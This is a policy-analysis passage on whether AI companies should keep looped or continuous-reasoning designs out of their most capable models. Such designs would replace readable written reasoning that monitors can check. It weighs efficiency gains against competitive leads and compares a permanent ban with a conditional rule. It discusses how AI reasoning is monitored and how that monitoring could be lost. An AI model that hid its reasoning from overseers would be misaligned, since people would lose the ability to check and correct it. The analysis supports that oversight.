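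The AI Futures Project's limit on risk would encourage this restraint. Companies that avoid long stretches of unreadable reasoning could more easily show that their models are safe, and they could agree to use safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient. A factor of ten equals 22 months of growth at today's rate. The known gain from looped layers is only about 1.3x, or two and a half months, so companies currently give up little by avoiding them.

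A permanent ban would be harder to defend. Carlsmith doubts that countries can restrict research on algorithms for decades, because such research is easier to hide than large numbers of chips. If a ban failed late, developers could gain speed and lose readable reasoning at the same time. A conditional rule would reduce that danger. Researchers could study these designs in small models and build tools to read them. Companies would keep the designs out of their most capable systems until independent tests showed that monitoring worked at least as well as it does with written reasoning.

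A company could follow that rule without its rivals only while the gain it gave up was smaller than its lead. At 3.55x a year, a lead of four to eight months is equivalent to a gain of 1.5x to 2.3x. The 1.3x gain from looping is below that range. In small models, continuous reasoning has reduced the number of reasoning steps by a factor of three. If that saving carried over to large models, the gain might exceed the range, and a leader would then need its rivals to accept the same rule.
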